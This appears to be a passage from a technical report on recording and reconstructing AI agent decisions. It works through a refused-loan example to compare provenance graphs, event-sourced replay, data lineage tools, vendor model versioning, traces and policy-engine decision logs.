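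Another way to deal with missing reasons is to require an argument before accepting a decision. In *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, Moghaddam (2026) proposes a graph whose nodes include claims, rules, evidence and assumptions. A language model drafts the argument, and a conventional program checks it. Every claim must link to evidence from an approved source or carry the label "assumption", which sends it to a human for approval. Every node the model wrote must also have PROV links to the model version, the prompt version, the retrieved documents and any human edits.

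For the refused loan, the main claim would be that the debt payments exceed the limit, supported by the income, the debts and the cap. The officer would then confirm an argument rather than a bare recommendation, and the applicant could see which part to attack. This improves on PROV alone. But the argument would have passed the check on 3 March, because the wrong income came from an approved source. It also wouldn't prove that the model refused for the stated reason. It would give the lender's official justification, which the law often requires and the lender would have to defend. Moghaddam supports the design with worked examples but hasn't tested it on real cases.

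Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious argument, in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*. They note that an agent may combine parts from several companies, each of which passes its own safety review, and still cause harm that no single review could have caught. Existing records mostly cover one component at a time. Without a record of the whole run, each company can blame the others. Hu and colleagues want provenance to show how much each party contributed, which they define as a difference between two probabilities:

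> contribution = Pr(harm, given the run as it happened) − Pr(harm, given the same run without that party's relevant decisions)

In the loan case, the harm is the refusal, and the income service is one of the parties. Correcting its figure to 2,400 euros lowers the ratio to 38.5%. If only the cap mattered, the probability of refusal drops from 1 to 0, so the service's contribution is 1. If the agent would still have refused half the time because of the score, the contribution is 0.5. Hu and colleagues then assign responsibility only to parties that could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

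A PROV graph supplies some of the information this calculation needs. It identifies the income service and shows which steps the service's figure reached. It can't supply the second probability, which concerns a run that never took place. Hu and colleagues accept this and call the measure "a theoretical anchor rather than a directly observed quantity". Investigators would have to estimate the second probability, for instance by running the agent again with the corrected income.

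The claim that provenance is necessary is convincing for agents assembled from many companies' parts. It is less convincing for a simple refusal under a fixed cap, where a few dated fields would be enough. It also isn't an argument for PROV in particular, since any format that records the whole run and its causes would meet the need. A lender could keep that record as an ordered log of events and build the graph from it only when somebody complains, much as PLEAD does.

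## Recording a decision as a replayable sequence of events

PLEAD builds its graph from values that an application has already stored. Under event sourcing, even the customer file on an employee's screen is only a summary that the program could delete and recompute from the event log.

Martin Fowler's *Event Sourcing* (2005) explains the design with a program that tracks ships. An ordinary program overwrites a ship's location whenever the ship docks. An event-sourced program first creates an event, such as "King Roy departs San Francisco", and then uses it to update the location. Fowler admits that a list of past ports is a small gain, since an ordinary log file could provide one. The larger gain comes from the rule that only events may change the ship's data. The log therefore contains every change to the data, so a program can rebuild the state at any past moment by starting from nothing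 and running the events in order up to that moment.

Greg Young, who came to this design through algorithmic trading, makes the strongest case for it in *Transcript of Greg Young's Talk at Code on the Beach 2014* (2021). He asked his audience how many had an audit log, and then how many could prove it was correct. An ordinary audit log is stored separately from the database, so the two can differ for years without anyone noticing. If the program computes the current state from the log, a missing event is likely to produce a wrong balance that somebody complains about.

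Young also argues that nobody can predict which facts will matter. In his example, a manager at an online shop asks whether customers later buy items they removed from their basket just before paying. If the database stores only the final basket, the shop can only start recording removals now. An event log already contains every removal, so a program can answer the question for the shop's whole history.

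The lender can't predict what an applicant will ask, and replay can restore only what someone recorded as an event. If no event covers what the loan officer saw, replaying the log can't show it.

### Rebuilding the refused loan

Replay applies one rule over and over:

> s_n = f(s_(n−1), e_n)

Here e_n is the nth event, s_n is the state after it, and f is the code that updates the file. The starting state, s_0, is empty. The result is exact only if f is deterministic, meaning that the same state and event always produce the same new state.

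The lender's log might contain these events:

| No. | Event | Recorded | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lender adopts policy version 7, cap 40% | before 3 March | before 3 March |
| 2 | Application arrives for 12,000 euros | 3 March | 3 March |
| 3 | Debt payments come to 925 euros a month | 3 March | 3 March |
| 4 | Agent retrieves policy version 7 | 3 March | 3 March |
| 5 | Credit bureau returns a score of 612 | 3 March | 3 March |
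| 6 | Income service returns 2,150 euros a month | 3 March | 3 March |
| 7 | Agent recommends refusal, 43.0% against 40% | 3 March | 3 March |
| 8 | Loan officer confirms refusal | 3 March | 3 March |
| 9 | Correction replaces 2,150 with 2,400 euros | 10 March | 3 March |
| 10 | Lender adopts policy version 8, cap 45% | April | April |
| 11 | Complaint arrives | 10 November | 10 November |

An employee has the program replay events 1 to 8 to find out what the lender knew on 3 March. Event 1 sets the cap to 40%, event 3 sets the debt payments to 925 euros and event 6 sets the income to 2,150 euros, so the payments come to 43.0% of income. Replaying all eleven events gives the file as of 10 November, with an income of 2,400 euros, a cap of 45% and a ratio of 38.5%. Events 4 and 6 also show that the agent received the old policy and the old income, which a history of the customer file alone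 would not show.

Replaying from the first event gets slower as the log grows, so some systems save snapshots of the state. Young (2017), in *Versioning in an Event Sourced System*, gives the example of a snapshot after event 990 of 1,000, which leaves only ten events to replay. He thinks snapshots are often not worth the trouble, because many systems can replay 1,000 events fast enough. Snapshots also go out of date when the software changes. If the lender wants its files to include the source of each income figure, it has to rebuild the old snapshots from the events.

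### Corrections and the two kinds of time

Event 9 leaves event 6 as it was. Young compares this rule to bookkeeping, in which accountants write in pen. An accountant who transfers 10,000 instead of 1,000 could take back 9,000, but will usually take back the full 10,000 and then transfer 1,000, so that an auditor can see both the mistake and the intention. For the same reason, event 9 should withdraw the figure of 2,150 and record 2,400, and not just add 250. (The rule against deleting events can conflict with the GDPR's right to erasure.)

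Event 9 has two different dates because the correction reached the lender on 10 March but concerned the applicant's income on 3 March. Fowler's sample code likewise gives every event an "occurred" date and a "recorded" date. With both, the employee can also ask what was true on 3 March as far as the lender now knows:

| Question | Events used | Income | Cap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the lender know on 3 March? | 1 to 8 | 2,150 euros | 40% | 43.0%, over the cap |
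| What does it now know about 3 March? | 1 to 9 | 2,400 euros | 40% | 38.5%, within the cap |
| What is on file on 10 November? | 1 to 11 | 2,400 euros | 45% | 38.5%, within the cap |

The second answer is probably the most important for the complaint, and it appears in neither the March file nor the November file.

To compute that answer, the program has to select events by both the date they apply from and the date the lender recorded them. Fowler warns that this gets very messy when the rules change too, and advises programmers to avoid it unless they really need it. A lender does need it, but perhaps only for a few facts such as income, debts and policy.

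### Answering outside calls from the log

A replay without safeguards would contact the income service again at event 6 and get 2,400 euros. It might also send the applicant a second refusal letter. Fowler prevents this by routing every outside call through software called a gateway. In normal operation, the gateway stores each answer it receives. During replay, it returns the stored answers and sends nothing out. Young would store the answer in the event itself, as event 6 does.

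Contracts sometimes forbid storing the data that replay needs. Young describes a system whose operator had agreed not to store the credit information it bought. The software had to request the score again whenever someone viewed the record, and the answer could differ each time. The lender should check its contract with the bureau before relying on replay, because a similar clause would keep the score of 612 out of the log.

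An agent's language model can be treated as another outside service during replay. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which a system records every input that could vary, including the model's reply, and re-runs only the ordinary code around the model.

### Reading old events with new software

By November the lender may have changed its software, and the new version must still be able to read the events from March.

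Suppose the new version adds a field for what was on the officer's screen. Young describes two ways to read older events without editing them. A converter can translate each event into the new format as the program reads it, which is called upcasting, or the program can match fields by name and fill in defaults for any that are missing. Either way, event 8 needs a value for the new field, and the only accurate one is "not recorded". A default such as "full file shown" would look like evidence that the officer had reviewed the case.

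Some real logs contain default values that look like recorded data. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 recorded agent runs on synthetic financial tasks. Whenever the software couldn't find a valid decision in the model's answer, it filled in the last option on its list, and a reader of the logs can't tell these entries from decisions the model made. For some models, the logs also listed a temperature of zero, although the software had never sent that setting. The logs did not consistently include each tool's inputs and outputs, so Khatchadourian could compare only the decisions and the names and order of the tools.

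A change in the rules can also distort a replay. In Young's example, a sales tax rises from 18% to 19%, and a program that recalculates the tax during replay charges 19% on old sales. He recommends calculating the tax once, at the time of the sale, and storing the result. For the same reason, event 7 in the loan log contains the ratio and the cap as well as the recommendation.

Fowler considers it an advantage that a company can fix a bug, re-run its events and get the state it should have had. But doing so can mislead someone reconstructing a decision. If a bug had led the lender to miscalculate the ratio, the repaired program would produce the correct ratio for 3 March, and the refusal would again make no sense. The lender can avoid this by storing results in the events. Otherwise it has to keep every old version of f and know when each one was in use.

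### Carrying the design over to agents

Engineers already use replay to stop long-running programs from losing their work in a crash. Durable-execution engines such as Temporal, DBOS and Restate record the result of each outside call. After a crash, the engine reruns the program from the beginning and uses the recorded results for calls that had already completed. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) classes Temporal's version as event sourcing. A lender that ran its agent on such an engine would get a log of the agent's calls without building one.

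Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, object that these engines rely on a developer to lay out the steps in advance, whereas an agent chooses each step as it goes. This is a serious problem for undoing half-finished work, because developers can't write an undo step for an action they didn't foresee. It matters less for reading a finished run, because replaying the recorded model replies should take the program through the same steps, as long as the code around the model is deterministic.

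In their own design, developed at Meta, an agent must log each intended action before carrying it out. Separate components then vote on the action, and the votes and final decision are logged too. If a policy check blocked the loan agent from contacting a second income service, the log would contain both the attempt and the block. Policy changes are also events, like event 10.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested recovery on a long file-checking task. The system used a slow agent's log to resume the work without repeating completed steps, and the new code ran 290 times faster. Recovery relies on a language model to interpret the log, so they don't guarantee that it will restore a clean state.

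Other designs use the log as the agent's memory. In *L3M* (2026), a single process writes the log, and everything else, including model replies and tool results, waits in its queue. Every event therefore has a fixed place in the order, and returning to an earlier point means replaying fewer events. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a tool that starts a new file each time an agent goes back and tries again. The file identifies the run and the step it branched from, so an investigator can find the attempts the agent abandoned.

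*ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes the system that comes closest to the proof Young asked for. Its agents only propose changes. Ordinary software checks each proposal, adds it to the log and recomputes the state. It then replays the log and compares the result with the stored state by using hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data. The hashes matched in a web page project with 49 events and in a larger project in which four agents had produced 86 events and finished 31 of 50 tasks.

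The larger log was only about 15 KB, partly because it used five event types instead of fifteen. Dos Santos Filho reasons that a reader can infer steps such as file writes from the remaining events. This is fine for managing a software project, but an inferred step is weak evidence if someone later disputes that it happened.

### Finding the right recorded answer

Replay also has to match each call to its recorded answer, and designs do this differently. According to *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (Jiang, Pan and Wu, 2026), the three durable-execution engines match calls by their position in the sequence and ignore their contents. If a programmer changes the income request from last month's pay to a yearly average and replays the run, the engine still returns the recorded 2,150 euros.

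Nakajima's *The Log is the Agent* (2026) matches requests to recorded answers by content. The software computes a hash of the whole request and looks up the answer stored under it. If the request has changed, the default mode makes a new call. A strict mode compares the replay with the log event by event and reports an error at the first difference. The lender should use strict mode, because otherwise a new answer from November could enter its reconstruction of March. But if the agent sent the income service the same request twice and got two different figures, both figures would be stored under the same hash, and the software would need something else to tell them apart.

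Nakajima's demonstration investigates three companies for an investor. It made 103 model calls and 48 tool calls and produced 671 events. A second run produced an identical log. The answers all came from prepared files, so the result supports the replay mechanism but doesn't show that a live agent would repeat itself. Nakajima acknowledges that the software would replay a million-event run in full, which could become slow.

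*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) matches each call to a recorded answer by the tool's name and how many times that tool has been called, so the second call to a tool gets that tool's second recorded answer. An extra or missing call stops the replay. But the replay doesn't detect when calls to two different tools change order, and a call that the programmer forgot to mark runs live instead of using a recorded answer.

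Chawla and Koul tested six small incidents, including one in which software mistook a dollar amount for a number of shares and sold about $190,000 of stock when asked to sell $1,000. Twenty replays reproduced every run exactly without calling a model. Recording added a median of 23 microseconds per call. Developers could also replay a run up to the mistake and continue with repaired code, which showed that the repair worked in all six incidents. The incidents used simulated models, and Chawla and Koul wrote the failures, repairs and tests together, so the results are limited evidence about messier cases.

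Jiang and colleagues identify each call by its place in the code and also store a hash of its contents. If the contents have changed, the run stops. In their tests, 22 repaired programs replayed 258 recorded calls without making any of them again. In a live test with six parallel image requests, the system made seven paid calls instead of twelve. Jiang and colleagues wanted to avoid paying for the same image twice, but the hash check would also stop the lender from attaching an old answer to a new question. Moving a call to another part of the program also stops the run, even when the move is harmless.

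All of these checks compare a program with its own log, so they can't show that the log is true. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, describes a recorder for agent runs that stops a replay with an error if anything diverges. In an earlier evaluation, *NovaFabric* (2026), the recorder captured 100% of model and tool calls. That figure came from the recorder's own records, and the paper acknowledges that it shows internal consistency, not agreement with what happened. If the income service had sent 2,400 euros and a faulty program had logged 2,150, every replay would return 2,150.

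In the same evaluation, the average slowdown with recording was 3.2%, but the confidence interval ran from −10.5% to +16.9%, so it is unclear whether recording slowed the agents down.

### What the order shows and what it leaves out

A log records a complete order of events, which a PROV graph doesn't have to do. In a PROV graph, an employee could wrongly link the recommendation to the corrected income, and the graph might still pass validation. In the loan log, the recommendation is event 7 and the correction is event 9, so the agent can't have used the corrected income. This works if one process numbers the events as they arrive. The numbering doesn't cover the income service's own records, and Nakajima doesn't resolve how to order events when several systems write to one log.

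A log can also restore everything on file at a given moment, including facts the agent ignored, which a graph of what the agent used might leave out. If the applicant had written an income of 2,400 euros on her form, replay would show that the lender already had this figure when the agent relied on 2,150.

A log that only lists events in order doesn't show which earlier events a decision depended on. The score of 612 comes before the recommendation, but so do all the other events from that morning, including those from other people's applications. The usual solution is to add two identifiers to each event. A correlation identifier is the same for every event in a case, so a program can find one applicant's events in a log that covers thousands of applicants. A causation identifier refers to the event that directly triggered the current one. Dos Santos Filho uses correlation identifiers to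 track which agent took on and finished each task, and Nakajima's events have a "caused_by" field.

By following causation identifiers back from event 8, a program can draw a chain much like a PROV graph. However, the trigger for a decision is often only one of its grounds. Event 6 triggered the recommendation because it was the last answer to arrive, but the recommendation also rests on the debt payments and the cap. Nakajima's demonstration handles this with separate links from each claim to its source document and evidence. The lender could do something similar by adding two lists to event 7:

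```
event:            7, refusal recommended
application:      4711         (correlation identifier)
caused by:        6            (causation identifier)
inputs supplied:  3, 4, 5, 6
stated grounds:   3, 4, 6
ratio and cap:    43.0%, 40%
```

The software can record the inputs reliably because it assembled the prompt. The stated grounds come only from the model's output. The score (event 5) is not among them but may still have influenced the decision.

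Replaying events can't establish why an agent acted, since two runs with identical events can have different reasons. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, give the example of an agent investigating a database failure. It might check a component because it is working through every layer in turn, or because it noticed a code in the error message, and the calls and results would be the same. Vispute and Kadam propose that agents record a reason at every step, but concede that an agent may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its choice.

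## Recording versions of data and models: lineage tools

The event log in the loan case records that the applicant's debt payments came to 925 euros a month, but not how the lender calculated that figure. At a large lender, it might come from a chain of overnight programs that read loan accounts and add up instalments. An error in any of them would end up in the agent's prompt.

Data and machine-learning engineers deal with such chains every day. Many would say that if a lender knows exactly which versions of the data, features, code and model it used, it can usually explain a disputed decision by retrieving and inspecting them. (A feature is an input value prepared for a model, such as monthly income.) The refused loan fits this view, at least if only the cap counted, because the old income and the old policy version then explain the refusal. The lender may not need to buy new software,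 because its engineers probably already use lineage tools to find out why a report is wrong or, at the largest banks, to comply with BCBS 239.

### How OpenLineage builds a graph

OpenLineage is an open standard for reporting lineage. Its project lead, Julien Le Dem, argues in *Extending OpenLineage with Facets* that data now pass through so many kinds of software that nobody can keep a clear view of them without a shared standard.

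OpenLineage's *Object Model* defines three core types. A dataset is a discrete collection of data; in a database, it should be a table. A job is a defined piece of work that reads or writes datasets. A run is one occurrence of a job, with a unique identifier. If a script totals customers' debts every night, the script is the job and each night's execution is a separate run.

Programs report their work in events. A job usually sends one event when a run starts and another when it completes, and either can list the input and output datasets. Later events add to earlier ones, so a program can wait until the end to report what it wrote. Together, the events for the run behind the 925 euros might contain:

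```
job:        total_monthly_debts
run:        7c1e-04 (shortened)
started:    3 March 2028, 02:00
completed:  3 March 2028, 02:14
inputs:     loan_accounts (snapshot 8841)
            card_accounts (snapshot 3127)
output:     monthly_debts (snapshot 9056)
code:       commit 5e1c9a
```

The snapshot numbers and the code version are facets, which are named pieces of metadata that a program attaches to a job, run or dataset.

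Each job has to report only its own part of the graph. Another job imports the card accounts and lists `card_accounts` as its output. Because both jobs use the same name for the table, the software that collects the events can connect them. It can repeat this step back to data from outside the lender. An employee who doubts the 925 euros can follow the chain, much as in a PROV graph, and check whether somebody changed the code the day before.

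The graph can contain false links. If the nightly job also reads customers' addresses to produce a mailing list, software that connects every input to every output would show the addresses as a source of the debt total. This mistake is damaging for a lender because it suggests that where people live affected their credit decisions. With OpenLineage's *Lineage Job Facet*, a job can list the actual sources of each output, down to individual fields.

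Old versions can also be lost, because in OpenLineage a new facet entirely replaces an earlier one with the same name on the same item. A lender should therefore keep the events themselves, since a collector that stored only the current facets would have November's snapshot number but not March's.

### Registered models and old tables

MLflow, an open-source tool that began at the software company Databricks, includes an experiment tracker that can store the settings, code version, test results and output files of each training run, including the model itself. MLflow's registry gives each registered model a name and a version number, and can link the version to the training run that produced it.

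ML Metadata, a library from Google, stores similar facts in a more general form. It records artifacts (such as a dataset or a model), executions (one run of a step) and events that mark an artifact as an execution's input or output. A program can trace a model back to the data that went into it.

These tools would help the credit bureau most. If the bureau stored a model version with every score, it could establish that version 14, say, produced the 612, then load that version and check the result. If it later discovered that version 14 was trained on faulty data, it could list everyone scored with that version. The bureau could do neither if its log contained only an alias. MLflow lets a team attach a label such as "champion" to its preferred version and move the label later, so someone reading a March log entry in November couldn't tell from "champion" which version produced the score.

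For data, table formats such as Apache Iceberg and Delta Lake keep old versions. Each write creates a new snapshot and leaves the earlier files in place for a while, so an employee can query a table as of a past moment:

```
SELECT income
FROM applicants TIMESTAMP AS OF '2028-03-03 10:05'
WHERE application = 4711
```

If the lender stored the income service's answer in this table at 10:04, the query returns 2,150 euros, because the correction didn't arrive until 10 March. But the query works only while the old files exist. By default, Delta Lake's clean-up command deletes files that a table stopped using more than seven days earlier. A clean-up on 18 March could remove the table's last copy of the 2,150 figure, almost eight months before the complaint.

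### Finding the income as it stood on 3 March

A history table is safer, because the old figure stays in it as an ordinary row:

| Income | Applies from | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 2,150 euros | 3 March | 3 March, 10:04 |
| 2,400 euros | 3 March | 10 March, 09:30 |

Suppose the agent recommended refusal at 10:05 on 3 March. An analyst who wants to check a batch of refusals would join the table of decisions to the table of incomes, matching each decision with one income row. The result depends on how the join picks the row:

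| Row the join picks | Income | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The newest row for the application | 2,400 euros | 38.5% |
| The newest row that applied at the time of the decision | 2,400 euros | 38.5% |
| The newest row that applied, and that the lender had recorded, at the time of the decision | 2,150 euros | 43.0% |

A join that filters only by the date a figure applies from is the easiest mistake to miss, because the analyst did ask for the income on 3 March. Both rows meet that condition, and the tie goes to the newer one. For a single application, the correct query is:

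```
SELECT income
FROM income_history
WHERE application = 4711
  AND applies_from <= '2028-03-03 10:05'
  AND recorded_at  <= '2028-03-03 10:05'
ORDER BY applies_from DESC, recorded_at DESC
LIMIT 1
```

If the analyst leaves out the `recorded_at` line, the query returns 2,400 euros, and the refusal looks like an error by the agent. The same problem occurs in model training. A model trained on corrected incomes has learned from information the lender didn't have when it made its decisions, so it may do worse on live applications than it did in tests.

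Even the correct query can fail if the recorded time is when a value was copied into the table, not when the agent received it. Suppose the agent gets the income straight from the service, and a nightly job copies it into the table at 02:00 on 4 March. A query as of 10:05 on 3 March then finds no income for this application. The analyst could extend the cut-off by a day, which works here but would return the wrong figure if a correction had arrived that afternoon. The lender can avoid the problem by storing what the agent received at the time it received it.

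### Connecting the versions to one decision

Engineers usually keep lineage for each batch run or dataset, not for each decision. The events for the nightly job show that snapshot 9056 could have supplied the 925 euros, but not that the agent read that snapshot. If the job ran again at 09:00 because of a fault, there are two candidate snapshots.

Nothing requires tools such as MLflow and OpenLineage to share a reference point for a particular decision, which is part of the fragmentation that Solozobov found. The lender can supply one by storing the snapshot numbers, policy version, code version and model version with the application number. These records take very little space, but the lender has to store them when the agent runs.

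The lender could also treat each loan assessment as a separate run. The OpenLineage definitions allow this, since a job can be a model or a query. The agent's work on 3 March would then have its own identifier and list of inputs. But the inputs would still be tables, so an employee would need the application number and a query like the one above to find the 2,150 euros in the income table. The lender would also have to send events for every application instead of a few each night.

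Column-level lineage helps a little. It could show that the lender's income column comes from the service's field for net pay, not gross pay. If the service filled that field incorrectly for a week, the lender could find every table and report that used the field. But column-level lineage doesn't record values, so it can't show that this applicant's income was 2,150 euros.

Logging each request narrows the gap much further. The software that runs the model stores the inputs, the model version and the output every time, so nobody has to work out the income with a join. An engineer who relies on such a log more or less accepts that lineage alone isn't enough, but the two work well together, because the request log contains the 925 euros and lineage shows where that figure came from.

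The gap exists partly because lineage tools serve people who check systems, not individual cases. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) translate the Act's duties into practical checks and sort them by whether they examine data, the model, processes or the final product. Single decisions have no category of their own, although one check calls for a log of the system's actions and decisions.

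### When a vendor hosts the model

A registry works well if the lender has the model file. But an agent's language model often runs on a vendor's servers, and the lender may see only the model's name. The lender then depends on whether the vendor keeps the same model under that name, and for how long.

In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic gives a fairly strong guarantee that each model ID refers to a fixed snapshot whose weights and configuration the company doesn't update. (Some older short names point to the latest dated snapshot instead.) But the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change without a change to the model ID, and this occasionally alters the model's behaviour slightly.

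Google's guarantee is weaker. Google says stable models "usually don't change". Names containing "latest" switch to each new release after two weeks' notice by email, but Google can also redirect the name of a specific model. On 8 October 2026, it announced that it was routing requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to `gemini-3.8-flash`, only eight weeks after making 3.7 Flash generally available. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` have also gone to `gemini-3.8-flash`, a model from a different product line, since 1 December.

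Rerouting keeps customers' software running, and applicants wouldn't benefit from a loan agent that stopped working overnight. But an error message is better for record-keeping, because the lender would notice it. After a silent switch, the lender's log may name a model that didn't produce the answer. If a new language model counts as a significant design change under the AI Act, rerouting could also end an agent's exemption without any decision by the lender or the software company.

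According to Microsoft, customers on its platform can set a deployment to move to each new default version, move only when the current version expires, or stop working when it expires. Microsoft also offers a router that picks a model for each request. InfoQ (2026) reported that Microsoft had changed the router's list of models without a new version number. Customers on the default settings gained two models they had never tested and lost four they might have been using. A customer can prevent this by restricting the router to chosen models.

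Retirement policies differ too. The table draws on Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the policies of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. For Amazon's Bedrock service, it uses AWS's *Model lifecycle* for models launched since 7 September 2026 and *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* for older ones.

| Vendor | Stated notice | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | at least 60 days | fail |
| OpenAI | at least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, sometimes two weeks for previews | fail |
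| Google, Gemini API | at least two weeks for previews | fail or go to a newer model |
| Microsoft | at least 30 days for previews | fail or go to a newer version |
| AWS | six months or 45 days, depending on the model | fail, for older models |

The same vendor may also handle a retired model name differently across services. On Google Cloud, a request for a retired model typically returns an error.

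OpenAI can give less notice of a model shutdown than its general policy suggests. On 14 October 2026, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027. The policy allows exceptions for safety or compliance, but OpenAI doesn't say whether one applied.

The loan complaint arrives 252 days after the refusal, which is longer than any notice period in the table, so a vendor could announce a model's retirement on 4 March and complete it before the applicant complains. The lender could still replay the decision from the recorded outputs, but it couldn't re-execute it without special access to the old model. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Anthropic preserves the weights of retired models and hopes to make those models publicly available again at some point, but a lender can't rely on that to answer a complaint.

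The lender should at least log the model name it requested, any model name returned with the answer, and the time of the request. The time can sometimes identify the model behind an alias. Google moved `gemini-flash-latest` to `gemini-3-flash-preview` on 21 January 2026 and to `gemini-3.5-flash` on 19 May, so a request on 3 March 2026 presumably went to the preview model. The lender should also save copies of the vendor's notices, because vendors rewrite them. An older version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations*, with entries up to September 2024, promised six months' notice for most models, rather than the 60 days promised in a later version.

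A lender that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids most of these problems. It can keep the model file and its hash, and register the model like any other.

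## Recording each decision in one purpose-built record or trace

A provenance graph, an event log and lineage may each hold only part of the evidence about a refusal. To avoid this fragmentation, Solozobov proposes a single record of each decision, written when the software makes it. The software has the inputs, the rule and the result together at 10:05 on 3 March, so it can record them then and nobody has to match them up in November.

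Many companies that run agents already keep something similar in the form of traces.

### What a standard trace contains

OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for traces. Its conventions give each kind of operation fixed names and fields, so that one company's tools can read another's traces. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each model call, document search and tool call, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds one for each run of an agent. With the default settings, a shortened trace of the refusal might contain:

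```
invoke_agent loan-agent         112 s    version 2.3
  retrieval lending-policies    0.2 s
  execute_tool credit_score     0.6 s    no error
  execute_tool income_check     0.4 s    no error
  chat model-x                  9.1 s    3,912 tokens in, 240 out
```

The figure of 2,150 euros is missing because, by default, the software leaves out prompts, instructions and model outputs, and it records a tool's arguments and results only if the lender opts in. The resulting entry, "Income service called, success", can't support a reconstruction. The field for the name of the model that answered is recommended but not required.

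This default is reasonable because prompts are large and often contain personal data, and the engineers who read traces shouldn't necessarily see customers' finances. For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access rules, and putting a reference on the span. This would suit a lender well, but the project still has to define a common way of writing the reference.

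The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and that by 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, considers the core concepts settled but warns that field names may change. A lender that keeps traces for years may therefore have to work with several sets of field names.

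### Traces that nobody kept

Companies often keep only a sample of their traces. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* gives the usual reason, which is that engineers don't need every trace to understand a system if most requests succeed at an acceptable speed. Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Sampling* suggests that most applications start by keeping a fixed percentage and gives 10% as an example. At that rate, there is a 90% chance that a given applicant's trace was not kept.

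Waiting until each request has finished to decide whether to keep its trace wouldn't necessarily help. Engineers typically use this method to keep traces of slow or failed requests, and the refusal was neither.

*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), an automated tool that checks compliance with the AI Act, flags sample-only logging as a gap under Article 12. The Act doesn't mention sampling, so this is an interpretation, but a sensible one for systems that decide individual cases.

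The objection is to how companies configure tracing. Uptrace notes that OpenTelemetry's software keeps every trace by default. OpenTelemetry says that if a company has set up a way to upload prompts and outputs, the software should upload them whether or not it keeps the trace. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* recommends full tracing for agents, though it promotes MLflow's own tool in the same sentence. A lender also has little reason to sample traces, since it handles far fewer loan applications than a busy website handles clicks.

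An otherwise complete trace can still fail to identify the person who oversaw a decision. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed Langfuse, an open-source tracing tool, partly to debug its AI features and partly to comply with Article 12. Its developers could then inspect individual model calls, but the traces identified only the customer organisation, not the person overseeing the system. To record that person, the company would have to change its login and logging systems, and it might face privacy objections. The same setup at the lender would not identify the loan officer.

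*Traccia* (2026) adds each human reviewer's identity, decision and comments to OpenTelemetry traces, which otherwise lack them. It also stores hashes of the inputs and outputs, which it says guarantee that the evidence faithfully represents the original interaction. A hash can reveal that somebody changed the data later, but it can't show whether the data, such as an income figure, was correct when it was recorded.

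### Logging the rule check

A policy engine is a program that checks requests against written rules. Open Policy Agent (OPA), a popular open-source one, can write a log entry for every check. Open Policy Agent lists the input, the result, the requester and the time among the fields. If the lender wrote its debt cap as an OPA rule, the entry might contain:

```
policy:        lending/debt_cap, version 7
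input:         income 2150, debt payments 925
result:        over cap
requested by:  loan-agent
time:          3 March 2028, 10:05
```

If the cap was the only factor, this entry nearly explains the refusal by itself. It is the best evidence any of the deployed tools would produce, mainly because the lender has moved the rule from the language model into ordinary code.

OPA's log can have gaps too. The lender can mask or erase sensitive fields, though the entry lists which ones. An OPA rule can also fetch data from another service while it runs. According to Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, if the resulting entry is too large, OPA drops its copy of the fetched data so that it can still send the rest. If the rule had fetched the income this way, the dropped data would include the 2,150 euros. OPA can also discard old entries when its buffer exceeds a set limit.

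These choices favour availability over a complete record. Styra's *Decision Logs Configuration*, for a commercial version of OPA, describes a mode in which the program returns each answer only after writing the log entry. This is the slowest option, but the delay is acceptable for decisions on loan applications.

### One schema for the whole decision

An OPA entry covers the rule check, but not the agent's searches, the credit score or the officer. Solozobov's Decision Event Schema tries to cover everything in six groups of fields:

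| Field group | Contents | Example from the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Decision context | inputs, with their sources and versions | 2,150 euros from the income service |
| Decision logic | rules, model outputs and how they combined | 43.0% against a cap of 40% |
| Decision boundary | links to other systems' decisions | the bureau's score of 612 |
| Quality indicators | confidence, risk level, missing or old data | age of the income figure |
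| Human override record | who changed the output, and why | the loan officer, if she had approved the loan |
| Temporal metadata | time, sequence number, hashes | 3 March, 10:05 |

Solozobov searched four academic databases for such a format, excluding any without published field definitions. Of the more than 25 formats he counted, he considers OPA's log the closest. He compared against OpenTelemetry's general specification rather than its conventions for generative AI, so his comparison somewhat understates what traces can now hold.

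Only ten fields are compulsory: the schema version, decision identifier, decision type, type of logic, output, whether a human overrode the output, time, sequence number, hash chain and evidence tier. The tier indicates how much else the record contains:

| Tier | Estimated size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1, lightweight | 200–500 bytes | the ten compulsory fields |
| 2, sampled | 2–5 KB | also the inputs and a shortened account of the logic |
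| 3, full | 5–20 KB | all six groups |

A valid tier 1 record of the refusal would contain neither the income nor the cap, so it would be useless to the applicant. Solozobov thinks tier 1 satisfies the basic recording duty in Article 12 of the AI Act, but not the GDPR's explanation duties. For high-risk systems he recommends at least tier 2 for every decision, and tier 3 when a human overrides the output or a value crosses an alert threshold. The company chooses which decisions get the "sampled" tier by their risk, not at random. Each record includes its tier, so an auditor can tell a deliberately short record from a damaged one.

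Tier 3 should be fast enough for a lender. In Solozobov's most pessimistic estimate, one worker process writes about three full records a second, or more than 250,000 a day.

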